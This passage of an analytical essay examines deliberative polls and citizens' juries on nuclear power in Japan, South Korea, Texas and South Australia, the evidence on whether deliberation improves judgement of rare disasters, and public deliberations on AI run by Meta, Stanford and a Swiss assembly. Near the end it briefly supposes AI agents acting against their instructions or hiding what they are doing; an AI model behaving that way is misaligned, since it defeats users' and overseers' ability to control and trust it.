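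Both positions had some merit, and the commission could have settled the time horizon before appointing anyone. Its spokesman said it had meant to work out the scope with both sides as it went along. Because the scope was still open, each side had prepared for a different discussion.

On 25 November the commission held a briefing instead of a planned public debate. Starting at 8:30 a.m., the three neutral advisers presented both cases for about three hours. The newspaper Hankyoreh (2026) reported that many of the hundred seats were empty and about a hundred people watched online. The advisers avoided answering audience questions to protect their neutrality. The briefing shows why the method relies on experts who disagree, since a neutral expert can describe a dispute but has no reason to press either side on its weak points.

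Three hundred citizens were due to meet from 11 to 13 December, and had started receiving a 208-page booklet only about two weeks earlier. Participants in 2017 had about the same time to read a sourcebook a third as long. On 8 December the Segye Ilbo reported that the experts who favored expansion had decided to return, so all three groups would attend. The government intends to report to the National Assembly in December and finish the electricity plan by February 2027.

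### Texas customers and their bills

The Texas polls of the 1990s are the best example of deliberation changing an energy system, although they asked people to judge their own electricity bills, which involved little danger. In 1995 Texas adopted rules requiring electric utilities to consult customers when planning new supply. The utilities found that ordinary surveys produced superficial answers and that public meetings drew the same few activists. With Fishkin's help, eight utilities held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, most with about 200 customers.

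Each company asked its customers how to meet future demand. The choices were renewable energy, efficiency measures, new fossil-fuel plants and power bought from elsewhere. Consumer groups, environmentalists and large industrial customers reviewed the briefing materials. The state's utility commissioners, who would approve the companies' plans, came to hear the participants and answer questions.

Averaged over the eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay more on their monthly bills rose from 52% to 84% for renewable energy and from 43% to 73% for efficiency. These are the organisers' figures, and they record stated willingness to pay a few dollars more rather than actual payments. In the early polls, however, the share who named renewables as the option to pursue first fell sharply, while the share who named efficiency rose. After learning that wind is intermittent, customers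 wanted it as part of a mix and were more willing to pay for that part.

The utilities wrote the results into their plans and began buying wind power. In 1999 Governor George W. Bush signed a law that opened the electricity market to competition, required 2,000 megawatts of new renewable capacity by 2009, and required utilities to meet a tenth of demand growth through efficiency. Developers built more than 900 megawatts of wind power in Texas in 2001 alone. The legislature raised the renewable target in 2005, and a year later Texas overtook California as the leading wind state.

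The polls were one of several causes. Texas has strong winds and cheap land, federal tax credits paid much of the cost, and wind companies and environmental groups lobbied hard while the legislature was rewriting the market rules. The polls gave legislators in a state built on oil and gas a reason to believe that ordinary customers would accept the cost. Without the polls, the requirement might have been smaller or come later, but nobody can say by how much.

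Competition also ended the planning rules that had led to the polls, so Texas stopped polling but kept its renewable requirement. The legislature voted in 2023 to wind down the requirement, when the state had many times more wind power than the law had ever required.

### South Australia's jury says no

In 2016 South Australia's government asked citizens about a proposal to import used nuclear fuel from other countries and bury it in the state. A royal commission led by Kevin Scarce, a former state governor, had recommended the project in May and estimated that it could earn more than A$100 billion beyond its costs over about 120 years. Jay Weatherill, the Labor premier who had set up the inquiry, was interested.

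An initial jury of about 50 people identified the questions the public should discuss. A second jury of about 350 then met over several weekends in October and November. It was one of the largest citizens' juries ever held, closer in size to a deliberative poll than to the usual panel of 34. Its members had to answer one question: under what circumstances, if any, could the state pursue the opportunity to store and dispose of nuclear waste from other countries?

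Two-thirds of the South Australian jurors said the state should not store other countries' nuclear waste under any circumstances. In their report of 6 November 2016, they wrote that Aboriginal communities had not consented and that the government had to respect that. They found the economic case speculative because it relied on customers and prices that nobody had secured. They also doubted that the government could manage such a project.

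Distrust had mattered at Keio too, but participants there could express it only by rating an option lower, while the Adelaide jurors could list trust as a condition that the state had failed to meet. The phrase "if any" also mattered because it let the jurors reject the whole proposal, not just negotiate its terms.

The government had promised to consider the jury's report alongside a wider public consultation, but had not committed to following it. About a week later Weatherill said he wanted to keep the idea open and proposed a statewide referendum, with a veto for the local Aboriginal community. By then the Liberal opposition had withdrawn its support, and a referendum had little chance of passing without the support of both main parties. He abandoned the plan in June 2017. The Liberals won the March 2018 election and did not revive it.

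Advocates of the repository complained that opponents were more likely to give up their weekends to take part, as critics had also said in Japan, but self-selection alone seems unlikely to explain a two-thirds majority. The more serious objection is that Weatherill used his political standing to back the process and then tried to avoid its result. The jury's verdict stopped the project by giving his opponents a strong reason to refuse, so a jury can have this kind of influence only when the government has opponents.

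### What the cases have in common

| | Japan, 2012 | South Korea, 2017 | Texas, 1996–98 | South Australia, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Council of ministers | President and Cabinet | Utilities, under state rules | State premier |
| Mandate | None announced | Promise to obey on the two reactors | Duty to consult, not to obey | Promise to consider |
| Option menu | Three nuclear shares for 2030 | Finish or cancel; then reduce, keep or expand nuclear power | Renewables, efficiency, fossil fuels, bought-in power | Open question, including "no" |
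| Time from result to decision | Six weeks | Two days | Months for company plans, one to three years for the law | One week to a first response, seven months to the end |
| Election in between | No, but the government lost power three months after deciding | No | Yes, with the same governor re-elected | No |
| What was done | Goal of zero in the 2030s, without full Cabinet approval | Reactors resumed; no new ones planned | Wind purchases; a law requiring renewables and efficiency | Referendum proposed, then project dropped |
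| Whether it lasted | No, dropped within months | Restart yes; phase-out until 2022 | Yes, and expanded | Yes |

A natural hypothesis is that governments act on a result when they have promised to and can carry it out before a new government takes over. Japan and South Korea fit this well. Japan's ministers had not promised to follow the result, and they adopted a goal for the 2030s three months before losing an election. President Moon had promised to follow it, responded in two days and had almost five years left in office.

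The South Australian jury's verdict held even though the government had not promised to obey it. The jury had rejected a proposal, however, so the state could comply by doing nothing. Japan's phase-out needed every government for a quarter of a century to keep choosing it. The winning policy in Texas required money every year, but wind farms soon had owners, workers and landowners who would defend it.

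South Korea allows the best comparison, since the same 471 people gave two answers on the same day to the same government. Their call to restart reactor construction, which builders could carry out at once, survived, while their call to reduce nuclear power depended on later governments and did not. This supports the view that timing matters, but the mandates also differed, because Moon had promised to follow the panel only on the reactors. Industry may also have influenced the outcome, since it wanted the restart and opposed the phase-out.

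At most, the four cases suggest that a government is more likely to act if it has promised to, and that the action lasts if it is quick, hard to undo or in the interest of someone powerful. South Korea's current deliberation could help test the two parts of this hypothesis separately. Its mandate is weak, but the timing is good, since the plan is due within about two months of the forum and Lee's term runs until 2030. If the citizens' range differs from what the planners want and the plan still stays within it, that would suggest prompt timing matters more than a formal promise.

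The cases may also make governments look better than they are, because politicians choose which questions to put to citizens. Moon could accept either answer on the reactors. Texan utilities could recover the cost of whatever their customers chose. Japanese officials expected the 15% option to win. Weatherill did get an answer he disliked, and he looked for a way round it.

The same selection could make the mandate look more powerful than it is. A leader who doesn't much mind which answer wins can easily promise to obey the result, while one with a strong preference will promise only to "consider" it or will not ask at all. Leaders who promised to obey would then tend to do so even if no promise had ever changed a leader's mind. South Korea's decisions in 2026 seem to fit this pattern. The government settled on two new reactors in January, using polls and two debates, and only afterwards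 opened the deliberation, on a share for 2040 that additional reactors would probably come too late to affect.

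## Whether deliberation improves judgement of unlikely disasters

A government can keep its promise to follow a citizens' panel and still make a bad decision if the citizens misjudged the danger. To tell whether deliberation makes such mistakes less likely, we need some idea of what it means to judge the risk of a rare disaster well.

### What good judgement requires

Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident in any one year. To a family living beside one reactor, that sounds close to never. But Japan had 54 reactors before Fukushima, and the options of 2012 looked 18 years ahead, to 2030. If all 54 had kept running, they would have accumulated 54 × 18 = 972 years of operation. The chance of getting through all 972 without a severe accident is 0.9999 to the power of 972, or about 0.91, which leaves about a 9% chance of at least one.

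The answer depends heavily on the assumed accident rate, and also on how fast the country closes its reactors.

| Chance of a severe accident per reactor per year | All 54 reactors run until 2030 | Fleet shrinks steadily to zero by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Closing the reactors halves the risk at every rate, but halving 9% is a much bigger benefit than halving 0.1%.

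The calculation also wrongly treats accidents as independent. One tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima. If severe accidents always struck three reactors together, and each reactor's risk stayed at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster by 2030 would fall to about 3%, but each disaster would involve three reactors.

A good judge of the risk of a reactor disaster has to notice that a tiny yearly chance at each reactor adds up across a fleet, and react when the estimated rate changes a hundredfold. They should also ask how far to trust whoever produced the estimate, and count the harm from whatever replaces the reactors, such as pollution from burning more coal.

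Whether 9% is acceptable is a question of values, as Weinberg argued about reactor risks in general. Whether deliberation worked therefore has to be judged by how people use the information, because a vote for zero nuclear power, or for 25%, can't show this by itself.

### What people learn and who changes their mind

The best evidence comes from polls with a control group. In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend to deliberate on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaire without deliberating. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants gained knowledge and some of their opinions changed a lot. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell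 from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group changed very little.

Discussion seems to change opinions more than reading does. The same paper cites earlier experiments in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. If that holds for Japan's 2012 poll, the change in opinion before the event probably came less from the booklet than from that month's protests and news.

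The 2021 American poll on climate and energy, which also had a control group, came closer to testing beliefs about facts. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that participants became more likely to agree with four factual statements about climate change, and that the most conservative participants changed most. Participants also became more worried about the environment, whatever their initial politics. Neither result measures how accurately participants judged risk, because the statements concerned whether climate change is a problem, not how likely any particular harm is, and people can become more worried without estimating the odds any better.

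*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that Democrats in that poll became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. Participants in Japan had become less supportive of nuclear power. Deliberation doesn't seem to consistently push opinion on nuclear power one way, which counts against the suspicion that it simply makes people more fearful.

Lindell, a political scientist, notes that studies suggest people with less knowledge change their opinions more. They may have the most to learn, but they may also have held their first opinions so loosely that almost anything would have moved them, as Converse found in ordinary surveys.

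A control group shows how common that second kind of change is. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied two large online deliberative polls organised with the technology company Meta. One had 6,342 participants in 32 countries and the other had 1,529 in four. The organisers randomly assigned people to deliberate or to join a control group that only answered the two surveys, a stronger design than the climate poll's two separate samples.

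Goyal and colleagues compared people in pairs to see whether the one who favoured a proposal more before the event still favoured it more afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is 1 when every pair keeps its order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Its typical value was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls in the larger poll, and 0.33 and 0.39 in the smaller one.

In other words, about 62 in 100 pairs in the larger poll kept their order among people who deliberated, compared with about 65 in 100 among people who only filled in the questionnaire twice. Chance would give 50. Deliberation reshuffled opinions on nearly every question, but only slightly more than time and a second questionnaire did.

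### Whether discussion pushes groups to extremes

Sunstein calls the drift of discussion groups towards extremes the "law of group polarization", and gives two causes. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so its members hear a lopsided selection. Members also compare their views with those of the others and shift to stay in favour with them.

In 2005 Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested in Colorado whether discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. They put about 60 people into ten small groups, each drawn from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. Each group discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and a climate treaty, and tried to reach a common position. Members recorded their own opinions anonymously before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became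 more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike.

Japan's result fits this pattern well. Most participants already approved of the zero option when they arrived, and more did at the end. Approval could have risen because participants learned something about reactors or because they talked themselves further into their first opinion.

Fishkin and his co-authors reply that a deliberative poll weakens both of the causes Sunstein identifies. The balanced booklet, the moderators and the random mixing of groups counter lopsided arguments. The final questionnaire is confidential, so participants gain little by going along with the crowd.

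The point about confidentiality is the weakest part of this reply, because the Colorado participants also answered anonymously and their views still shifted. The balance of arguments is probably more important, since the Colorado groups were like-minded by design and had no balanced briefing. But random assignment can't fully prevent the same problem, because in a country that leans one way on nuclear power, most randomly formed groups will lean that way too.

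America in One Room supports the reply. Fishkin and his co-authors chose 26 proposals on which the two parties were far apart, with at least 15% of each at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties were closer on 22 of them, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group. Over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. On a thermometer scale from cold to warm feelings, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14, while the control group's ratings did not change.

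Fishkin and colleagues chose the 26 proposals because the parties began far apart on them. This made convergence more likely, since people who have answered 0 or 10 can only move inwards. Comparison with the control group deals with that problem. But on the 21 proposals that didn't meet the selection criteria, the parties moved significantly closer on only five. Deliberation seems to bring people together mainly where they start far apart.

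Records of 21 deliberative polls, most of them in Britain and the United States, cover 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. The group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in 45% of these pairings. Groups moved towards the initial opinions of their male, better-educated or richer members in slightly under half the cases, so there is little sign that these members usually led the others.

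South Korea's 2017 deliberation on two part-built reactors also looks less like polarisation than it first appears. Among participants who had an opinion in the first survey, 57% wanted to finish the reactors, close to the 59.5% at the end. Most of the change can be explained by undecided people dividing in roughly the same proportions as those who already had an opinion.

On some questions, however, deliberation drives people apart. In the larger of the two Meta polls, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on only 2 of 71 among controls. In the smaller poll it grew on 4 of 44 questions among participants and 1 of 44 among controls. Goyal and colleagues also cite a review of eighty papers, about half of which found that deliberation increased polarisation and half that it decreased it. The polarisation described by Sunstein's law seems to be a tendency of like-minded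 groups without much structure. A well-run deliberative poll avoids it on most questions, but nobody can tell in advance which ones.

Another result from Goyal and colleagues is more worrying than polarisation for judgement of rare disasters. They used a language model to rate 6,232 statements from discussions in a 2021 poll of 617 people, run with 38 American colleges and universities. A group's opinion moved towards the positions its members had argued for, even among those who hadn't spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers justified their points, but introducing new ideas made no detectable difference.

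The researchers take this as a sign that people respond to good reasons. But the model gave a high score for justification to statements that included "examples or anecdotes". In a discussion of reactors, a story about an evacuated town near Fukushima would score well, while a statement that accidents are rare might not. Sunstein complains that vivid examples crowd out probabilities. This poll had no control group and covered political reform, climate and the economy, so it can't show that anecdotes mislead people about disasters, though it gives some reason to check.

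### How long the changes last

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the Dallas participants and their control group for more than a year. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a single left-right score. The participants' scores changed considerably over the weekend, but ten months later they had moved most of the way back and no longer appeared to differ from the control group's.

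In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 points, while the participants preferred him by 28.2 points. With samples of several hundred, chance alone can't explain a gap that large. The researchers found no sign that different kinds of people had dropped out of the two groups, or that the groups saw the government's handling of the pandemic differently.

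The proposed explanation is that the weekend made participants more politically engaged. A year later, they followed the campaign more closely and had become more likely to think their own opinions worth listening to. They were also better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress, although they had been no better at it right after the event. The effect on votes was strongest among people in the middle of the political scale and those without a college degree, and people who began with the least political knowledge gained the most in engagement. The explanation is plausible, but it is odd that the two groups' votes differed so much after participants' policy opinions had returned to normal. An unmeasured difference between the groups could account for part of the gap.

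The climate poll also had a follow-up a year later, before the 2022 congressional elections. Participants who thought climate the most important issue were 10% more likely than similar controls to want a Democratic Congress, while participants who didn't think it important were 23% less likely. There was no such difference for crime and the state of democracy, which the event hadn't covered. Participants apparently still connected climate with their vote.

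Fishkin and colleagues argue that public consultation is not harmed when participants' new opinions fade, because the government can still learn from the sample what people think when the arguments are fresh, and act on it. This argument works well for a decision that ministers can carry out at once, but less well for a long phase-out. If even the participants return to their earlier opinions, ministers who defend the policy a few years later will be relying on a view that few voters hold.

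### What could distort the answers

Volunteers differ from people who decline, and having a control group doesn't make them typical. The Dallas researchers checked for this and found no significant difference between participants and controls on five of seven general political knowledge questions, or in how they regarded people who strongly disagreed with them. Japan's poll did worse on this count, with low attendance and an early lean towards zero nuclear power.

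A sample that matches the public on age, sex and opinion can still differ from it in the trait that matters most here, comfort with numbers and uncertain evidence. People who did well on the energy quiz were overrepresented in Japan's poll, so its results may overstate how well the rest of the public would handle small probabilities.

The organisers also choose the option menu and the experts. A control group can't show how the menu affects the result, because both groups answer the same questionnaire. Revel and Pénigaud mention a relevant criticism by sociologists, that polls create public opinion by demanding answers to questions someone else has framed. An advisory committee from opposing camps makes a lopsided menu less likely, as did the neutral fact-checkers whom the Dallas groups could consult, but neither measures the menu's effect. Organisers could measure it by giving random halves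 of the sample different menus. If half of the participants at Keio had been able to choose a phase-out by 2050, we would know how many of the 133 supporters of zero by 2030 really wanted that date. Organisers could test the choice of experts in the same way, by having a different panel address each half.

The last speaker may have too much influence, as Kim and Yim argued about South Korea's closing speeches, and the only way to detect this is to vary the order of speakers for part of the sample. The Dallas participants returned to their old opinions, perhaps because the weekend's final impressions had faded. Ten months of a bitter election campaign could equally explain the change.

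Answers may also reflect trust in institutions more than estimates of probability. Few people in Japan trusted nuclear experts or power companies in 2012, and someone who gave the zero-nuclear option a 10 may have been judging the power company rather than the safety of its reactors.

A participant can reasonably estimate a much higher risk than the official figure implies. Suppose the official accident rate is 1 in a million per reactor per year, and a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. For 54 reactors until 2030, the chance of a severe accident is 0.1% at the official rate and 9.3% at the higher one. Weighting these by 90% and 10% gives about 1%, ten times the official figure. Organisers can't use an ordinary questionnaire to distinguish this participant from one who ignored the official figure. They would have to ask people for their own estimate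 of the risk and how far they believe the official one.

### Who would come, and whom they trust to decide

*Technical issues and engagement processes* divides people by outlook into four types. Hierarchists value clear rules and ranks, egalitarians value equality and solidarity, individualists prefer to be left alone, and fatalists feel that events are out of their hands. The paper cites earlier research by Trousset and colleagues, who found that hierarchists and egalitarians were more likely than the others to say they would take part in deciding where nuclear facilities go. Fatalists had little wish to take part because they didn't believe they could influence anything.

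Hierarchists generally support nuclear power, while egalitarians generally oppose it. A forum of volunteers could therefore include a balance of supporters and opponents but still miss most of the people who feel powerless. An organiser who checked only opinions on nuclear power would not notice their absence.

In the paper's own survey, from June 2014, 1,609 Americans were asked to imagine that a small town within 50 miles of their home had volunteered to store used nuclear fuel. A random half read that a panel of citizens would decide whether to build the storage site, and the other half read that a panel of experts would. Income, education and voting habits were weak predictors of support for either panel. Men and fatalists were more favourable to the expert panel.

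People who had sat on a jury and disliked it were less willing to rely on a citizen panel than those who had enjoyed it or had never served. If this carries over to mini-publics, a badly run one could reduce support for later ones.

Egalitarians were more likely than others to oppose a citizen panel's decision to build, though they might seem likely to support such panels. The survey had no question about a panel that decided not to build, so we can't tell whether egalitarians would have supported the process if they had agreed with the outcome. The question was also hypothetical, and people may react differently to a real store nearby.

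Some people take advice from a citizen panel. In Oregon, a panel of 20 randomly chosen voters studied a proposed law for three and a half days, and the state sent the panel's statement to every household with a registered voter. In a survey experiment, support for a measure fell substantially among people who read that a panel had overwhelmingly opposed it, though many who had favoured the measure still did.

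### How to measure judgement of small probabilities

Researchers have often measured how deliberation changes knowledge and attitudes, but they have hardly tested whether it makes people more accurate about small probabilities or more responsive to them. One obstacle is that nobody knows the true accident rate for reactors, so researchers can't check participants' estimates against it. They can still test responsiveness by giving groups briefings with different accident rates, but testing accuracy also requires questions with known answers.

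The organisers would recruit 1,200 people willing to attend and randomly choose 600 of them to deliberate in 60 groups of ten. The other 600 would read the same booklets at home and answer the same questionnaires, so that any difference between the halves came from the event and not the reading. In each half, some people would get a booklet that put the accident rate at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the rest would get one that put it at 1 in a million. Everyone in a small group would get the same version.

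Everyone would answer three kinds of question before and after:

- The chance of at least one severe accident across 54 reactors in 18 years, given the booklet's rate. The right answers are about 9% and 0.1%.
- The yearly chance of other rare accidents that have long records, such as dam failures and airliner crashes, which the booklet wouldn't mention. Someone who guesses 1 in 100 when the record says 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of a hundred.
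- How much nuclear power they want, the highest accident rate they would accept for it, and what they personally believe the rate to be.

If discussion corrects probability neglect, people who read that the accident risk is 1 in 10,000 will want less nuclear power than people who read that it is 1 in a million, and this gap will be wider among people who deliberated than among people who only read. Participants are also asked what they believe the risk is, because someone who read 1 in a million but thinks the real figure is 1 in 10,000 isn't ignoring probability by voting for zero nuclear power.

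Members of a group influence one another, so 300 people in 30 groups provide about as much evidence as 200 separate people would, assuming a mild resemblance within groups. An experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect if discussion widened the gap by about 18 percentage points, which is large but smaller than the biggest shifts in Dallas. Detecting a smaller effect would take several such events with the same design.

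The dam and airliner questions would be the hardest test. Participants could learn to multiply 54 by 18 from the booklet or an expert on the panel, so a better score on the reactor question might reflect only that. If they also became more accurate about dangers that nobody had discussed, deliberation would have improved their judgement of rare disasters in general. Asking all the questions again six months later would show whether the improvement lasted.

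## What deliberations on AI have asked and what came of them

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI. Since 2023, though, companies, universities and a few governments have brought several thousand people together to discuss it, and pollsters have questioned many more who had no chance to study it. Only one of the events below, a book talk, asked people how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

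### What people say before they deliberate

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, four of them from September and October.

| Poll | What it asked | Share who think AI is too fast or should slow |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster? The first two answers added "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
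| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or about right? | 59% |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |

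The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart and offered nearly the same choices, yet the totals differ by 22 points, of which sampling error could account for about four. In the Quinnipiac poll, 14% chose the current pace, against 37% in the CBS poll. CBS asked only about speed, while Quinnipiac gave people a reason to stop and a point at which companies could start again, and few people want to say they oppose checking whether something is safe. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

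In the summer of 2012, Japan's ministers could find a media poll to support either of two nuclear options. Similarly, American politicians who want to halt AI development until companies have tested it can cite 77% support, while those who want to continue can point out that only 12% chose a stop when the question didn't mention safety.

Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four polls that published a breakdown, by 10 to 27 points. But a majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast in three of the four.

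People who say AI is developing "too fast" could be worried about jobs, schoolwork or catastrophe. The AP-NORC poll gives a better idea of what they want done. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares in both parties. About as many want protecting American workers to be a priority. Human control was easy to support because the question didn't ask what people would give up for it.

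### What companies asked about chatbots and agents

Deliberation is supposed to make people face such costs, but none of the organisers of the five main deliberations on AI put catastrophic risk on the agenda. In Switzerland the citizens chose their own issues, and none of their proposals addressed that risk.

| Event | Who organised it | Participants (control group) | Subject | Nearest question to catastrophic risk |
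|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | 1,545 (1,108) | How chatbots should behave | Whether answers should be predictable |
| October 2024 | Meta, with Stanford | 887 (1,033) | What AI agents should remember and do unprompted | Whether agents should tell users what they are doing |
| October 2025 | Stanford | 202 nationally and 52 in Colorado (273 and 67) | Colorado's law on automated decisions | Legal responsibility of developers |
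| November 2025 | Six companies, with Stanford | 503 | Uses and limits of AI agents | Human approval before an agent acts |
| November 2025 | EPFL AI Center, Switzerland | 40 (none) | Chosen by participants | Limits on AI's power to decide; independent audits |

Meta runs its Community Forums as deliberative polls with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. Participants meet by video, and software moderates the small groups, managing the queue of speakers and prompting people who have stayed silent.

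For the forum of October 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. About 9% of them took part, compared with 4.2% in Japan in 2012. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) presents the results as generalisable to each country's population, which is too confident. YouGov's panel members had already volunteered to answer online surveys. About six in ten participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than other people in their countries. YouGov weighted the answers by age, sex and education, but that wouldn't remove this difference.

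Participants rated 38 proposals before and after the weekend. The figures below are the shares in favour, from the lowest of the four countries to the highest.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots use past conversations even if the user doesn't know | 34–45% | 25–38% |
| They do so if the user knows | 67–78% | 74–84% |
| They do so if the user knows and can see and delete the history | 67–78% | 78–88% |
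| Chatbots use the person's other online activity | 33–70% | 32–65% |
| They do so with the person's permission | 59–84% | 58–83% |

Deliberation made people more responsive to consent. Among Americans, the gap in support between using past conversations with the user's knowledge and using them without it grew from 23.5 points to 40.5. Researchers would want to see the same responsiveness to accident rates, but consent is much easier to grasp than a small probability, so this result doesn't guarantee that deliberation would have the same effect there. The shifts in general also warrant caution, because in the smaller of the two Meta polls that Goyal and colleagues analysed, which was almost certainly this one, people who deliberated reshuffled their opinions only slightly more than those who merely answered twice.

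Participants discussed whether chatbots should be humanlike, what sources they should use and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. Catastrophic risk was not on the agenda. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's invitation, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, listed misuse, job losses and human dependence among the risks. The proposals closest to catastrophic risk were about predictability, but they weighed consistent answers against "edgy" ones. These proposals concerned a chatbot's manners, and a polite system might still act against its instructions.

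The October 2024 forum moved to India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and took up AI agents, which carry out tasks for people as well as answering questions. According to *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, which houses the Lab, the 19 proposals covered memory, personalisation and emotional cues. Participants wanted agents to ask before assuming things, and were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without telling them. This is a question about human control, though here the person losing control is a customer who doesn't know what an assistant is doing. On its page about the event, *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta looks forward to "personal superintelligence on the horizon", but it had not asked participants whether they wanted superintelligence or what might go wrong with it.

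Questions about control became more direct in November 2025, when Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta in an industry-wide forum with 503 people from the United States and India. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit partner, asked what leeway and limits agents should have when they act for users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as a person's approval before an agent finalised an action. Neither the Lab's summary nor the one in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives percentages, so the size of that change isn't clear from these summaries.

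An approval step protects a customer from an agent that buys the wrong flight. It does much less against an agent that hides what it is doing, or against a user who approves every step of an attack. The forum's guiding questions, on how people should use agents and where they see the most value, covered neither case, and catastrophic risk wasn't on this agenda either.

The companies could have asked how much catastrophic risk to accept from AI. Meta says it picks topics that matter to society, pose hard trade-offs and allow several solutions beyond a single product, and this question fits that description well. Meta has since held forums with 550 people on AI-powered wearable devices, where the subject was privacy and user controls, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*. A company has an obvious reason to ask customers about features it could offer them and to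 avoid asking whether it should build its next model.

### Automated decisions by employers and governments

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a deliberative poll on AI legislation. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an agenda taken from the Colorado AI Act, a state law about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. Participants discussed these uses, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems.

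The agenda did not cover catastrophic risk, or even generative AI, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The closest topic was legal responsibility, because the question of whether a developer should be responsible for harm that someone else causes with its system also arises when someone uses the system to make a biological weapon. But a rejected job applicant can appeal and sue, and a court can work out what she lost, while few of those remedies would help after a catastrophe.

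The poll was also small. By the rule of thumb for random samples, the margin of error is about 7 points for a percentage from 202 people and about 14 points for one from 52. The 52 Coloradans would have to differ from their control group of 67 by roughly 18 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The project page describes the design but doesn't report how much opinions changed.

Governments' own use of AI has been a more common subject. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled deliberative poll in Norway on using AI to resettle refugees, move people from welfare into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall as they learned about the cases. In December 2024, the Taiwanese online consultation platform vTaiwan held a workshop on regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 53% of participants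 changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30% changed theirs on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

In 2026 Snohomish County, Washington, asked residents how its offices should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centres. They did not cover catastrophic risk, which was sensible because a county can act on advice about its own software but has no power over the companies that build the most capable systems.

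### What Swiss citizens chose to discuss

Catastrophic risk was absent from the Swiss assembly, and a sponsor's agenda can't explain this because participants identified the issues themselves. The EPFL AI Center, a research centre at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, held the assembly with the University of Geneva over two weekends in November 2025. By the end of the first weekend, participants had eight clusters of issues. On the second, they discussed which mattered most, merged some and set one aside, which left five.

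EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and that 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a university degree and less likely to be on the political right, so the organisers used a weighted draw to select 40 who better matched the population.

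Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 63% were already very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 81% were that concerned about malicious uses such as hacking. When asked to pick up to two priorities for Swiss policy, they gave 21% of their choices to preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, almost the same share as ethics and transparency but well below data protection at 36%. About nine in ten people who received the letter didn't reply, so the region as a whole may be less worried.

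The assembly's 20 proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for work made by humans, a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs and theatre so that people keep meeting one another. None is about a large-scale disaster or loss of control over AI. The closest are an independent body to check whether AI providers and users follow good practice, and a federal task force against cybercrime.

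Participants did raise loss of control in the general message introducing their report. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and called for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions by itself. But they didn't turn this into a proposal, so the authorities had nothing definite to accept or refuse.

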